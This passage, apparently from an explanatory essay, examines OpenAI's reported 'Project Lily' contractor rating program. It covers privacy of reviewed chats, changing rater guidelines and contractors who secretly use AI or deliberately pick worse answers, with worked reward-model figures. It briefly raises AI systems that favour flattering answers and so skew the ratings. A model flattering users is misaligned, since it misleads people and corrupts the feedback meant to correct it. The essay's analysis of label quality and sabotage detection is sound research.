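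The privacy problem is hard to avoid when the prompts come from real users. Some of the users whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. OpenAI removes usernames and filters out personal details, but it admits that the filter can miss some details or remove too much. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that Anthropic uses human review for users who opt in, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. OpenAI opts users of its consumer plans in by default.

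Project Lily may not be a fix for the April 2025 update, since OpenAI was paying contractors to judge answers long before then. It may well use both contractors' ratings and users' votes now. A thumbs-up records what a user liked, while a contractor's rating is supposed to record what OpenAI wants, which evidently includes less flattery. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* points out that the leaked material doesn't identify the model the ratings are for. No public data connect the ratings to a change in any model. To find out whether the guidelines help, OpenAI could collect contractors' ratings and users' votes on the same answers, train a reward model on each, and compare how often the two prefer flattery.

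### Guidelines that keep changing

One reviewer told 404 Media that Project Lily's guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. This is the opinion of one reviewer among hundreds, and some of the contradictions may be conflicts between criteria, with no rule for which takes priority. For example, the guide asks for warmth, while International Business Times reports that OpenAI also wants more restrained and professional language. A contractor who worries about cold answers, as expert B on the psychiatrists' panel did, will rate a restrained answer lower than a colleague who doesn't, and both can cite the guidelines to justify their ratings.

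Frequent changes to guidelines are apparently normal. Apple's guidelines for people who rate its digital assistant's replies leaked in 2025. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025), version 3.1 came out in September 2024 and version 3.2 seven weeks later. Version 3.3 is dated 27 January 2025, eleven weeks after version 3.2. Search Engine Land, which obtained version 3.3, describes a 170-page document with criteria such as truthfulness, harmfulness, conciseness and overall satisfaction. Apple's raters also start by assessing the user's request, but unlike Project Lily's contractors, they judge truthfulness as one of the main criteria.

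A further revision in March 2025 caused a political argument. According to AppleInsider, Politico reported that the changes, which reached about 200 workers at a subcontractor in Barcelona, appeared designed to please President Trump. Apple and the subcontractor denied any change in policy but did not deny that they update the guidelines regularly.

Revisions to the guidelines are often improvements, but they cause trouble when old and new labels end up in the same training set. Suppose 60% of contractors prefer answers with emojis before a new rule tells them not to, and 10% do afterwards. A reward model trained only on the new labels scores the emoji version 2.20 points lower. If half the labels predate the rule, 35% of all labels favor emojis and the gap is only 0.62, so the old labels cancel most of the rule's effect.

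Developers can avoid this by storing the version of the guidelines with every label. They can also send contractors the same small set of answers after each revision to see what has changed, similar to how OpenAI's summarisation team used a fixed kind of comparison to detect drift. It is unclear from the public accounts of Project Lily whether OpenAI does either.

### Contractors who use AI or don't read the answers

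The 2020 summarisation project had about 80 contractors, and the researchers could talk to them individually. A week after the first report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that work across various OpenAI projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. At that size, contractors ask one another for advice on Slack, and some have the job of reviewing other contractors' work. Advice from colleagues can make labels more consistent, but it can also spread misunderstandings of the guidelines.

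Reviewers also look for people who use AI to do the job. All three contractors Cox interviewed about OpenAI's projects said the rules forbid this, and two said people had lost their jobs over it. One said they saw colleagues using AI "all the time". Another admitted doing so and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

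Cox connects this with model collapse, in which models get worse after training on text that other models wrote. The risk here is different because a rating isn't text for a model to imitate. An AI can be a decent judge of answers, and several of the projects described earlier used one openly. But when a contractor secretly copies an AI's verdict, OpenAI pays a person, reportedly over $50 an hour on Project Lily, for an opinion it could have gotten directly from an AI. If OpenAI had known the source of the label, it might have weighted it differently or not used it at all.

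Reviewers have to spot this without AI detectors, which the internal document calls unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, heavy use of em dashes and suspiciously fast work. They mustn't tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because that would make it easier to hide. This is understandable, but an honest contractor who uses a lot of dashes can't find out what raised suspicion. It also makes the review less useful as training than the feedback in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. And the clues are mostly in the writing, so they won't reveal someone who asks a chatbot for the rating and then writes the critique by hand.

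A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random or deliberately chose the worst answer. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor as doubting that this mattered much, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

That is roughly right when annotators choose at random, but wrong when they deliberately pick the worse answer. Suppose careful annotators pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.85. If a fifth of all annotators choose at random, the better answer still gets 66% of the votes and the gap is 0.66. If that fifth always picks the worse answer instead, the share falls to 56% and the gap to 0.24. The gap disappears when two in seven annotators do this.

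Saboteurs are at least easy to catch. On these assumptions, two careful annotators agree 58% of the time, while a careful annotator and a saboteur agree only 30% of the time. Someone who chooses at random is harder to catch, because they agree with a careful annotator 50% of the time, and over 150 shared pairs, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about 4 points.

Annotators who rely on AI may be the hardest to catch by this method. If the AI usually judges well, they will agree with careful annotators on most pairs, and if they consult the same AI, they will agree with one another even more. If that AI prefers flattering answers, its users will do as much damage as saboteurs on pairs where flattery decides their choice, but their overall agreement will still look fine.

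Four anonymous contractors can't establish how common any of this is among thousands. OpenAI could estimate it by mixing test pairs into the normal work, using pairs whose answers its researchers have already discussed and agreed on. Some should be pairs that popular chatbots reliably get wrong, because a contractor who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as a particular chatbot is probably asking it for answers.
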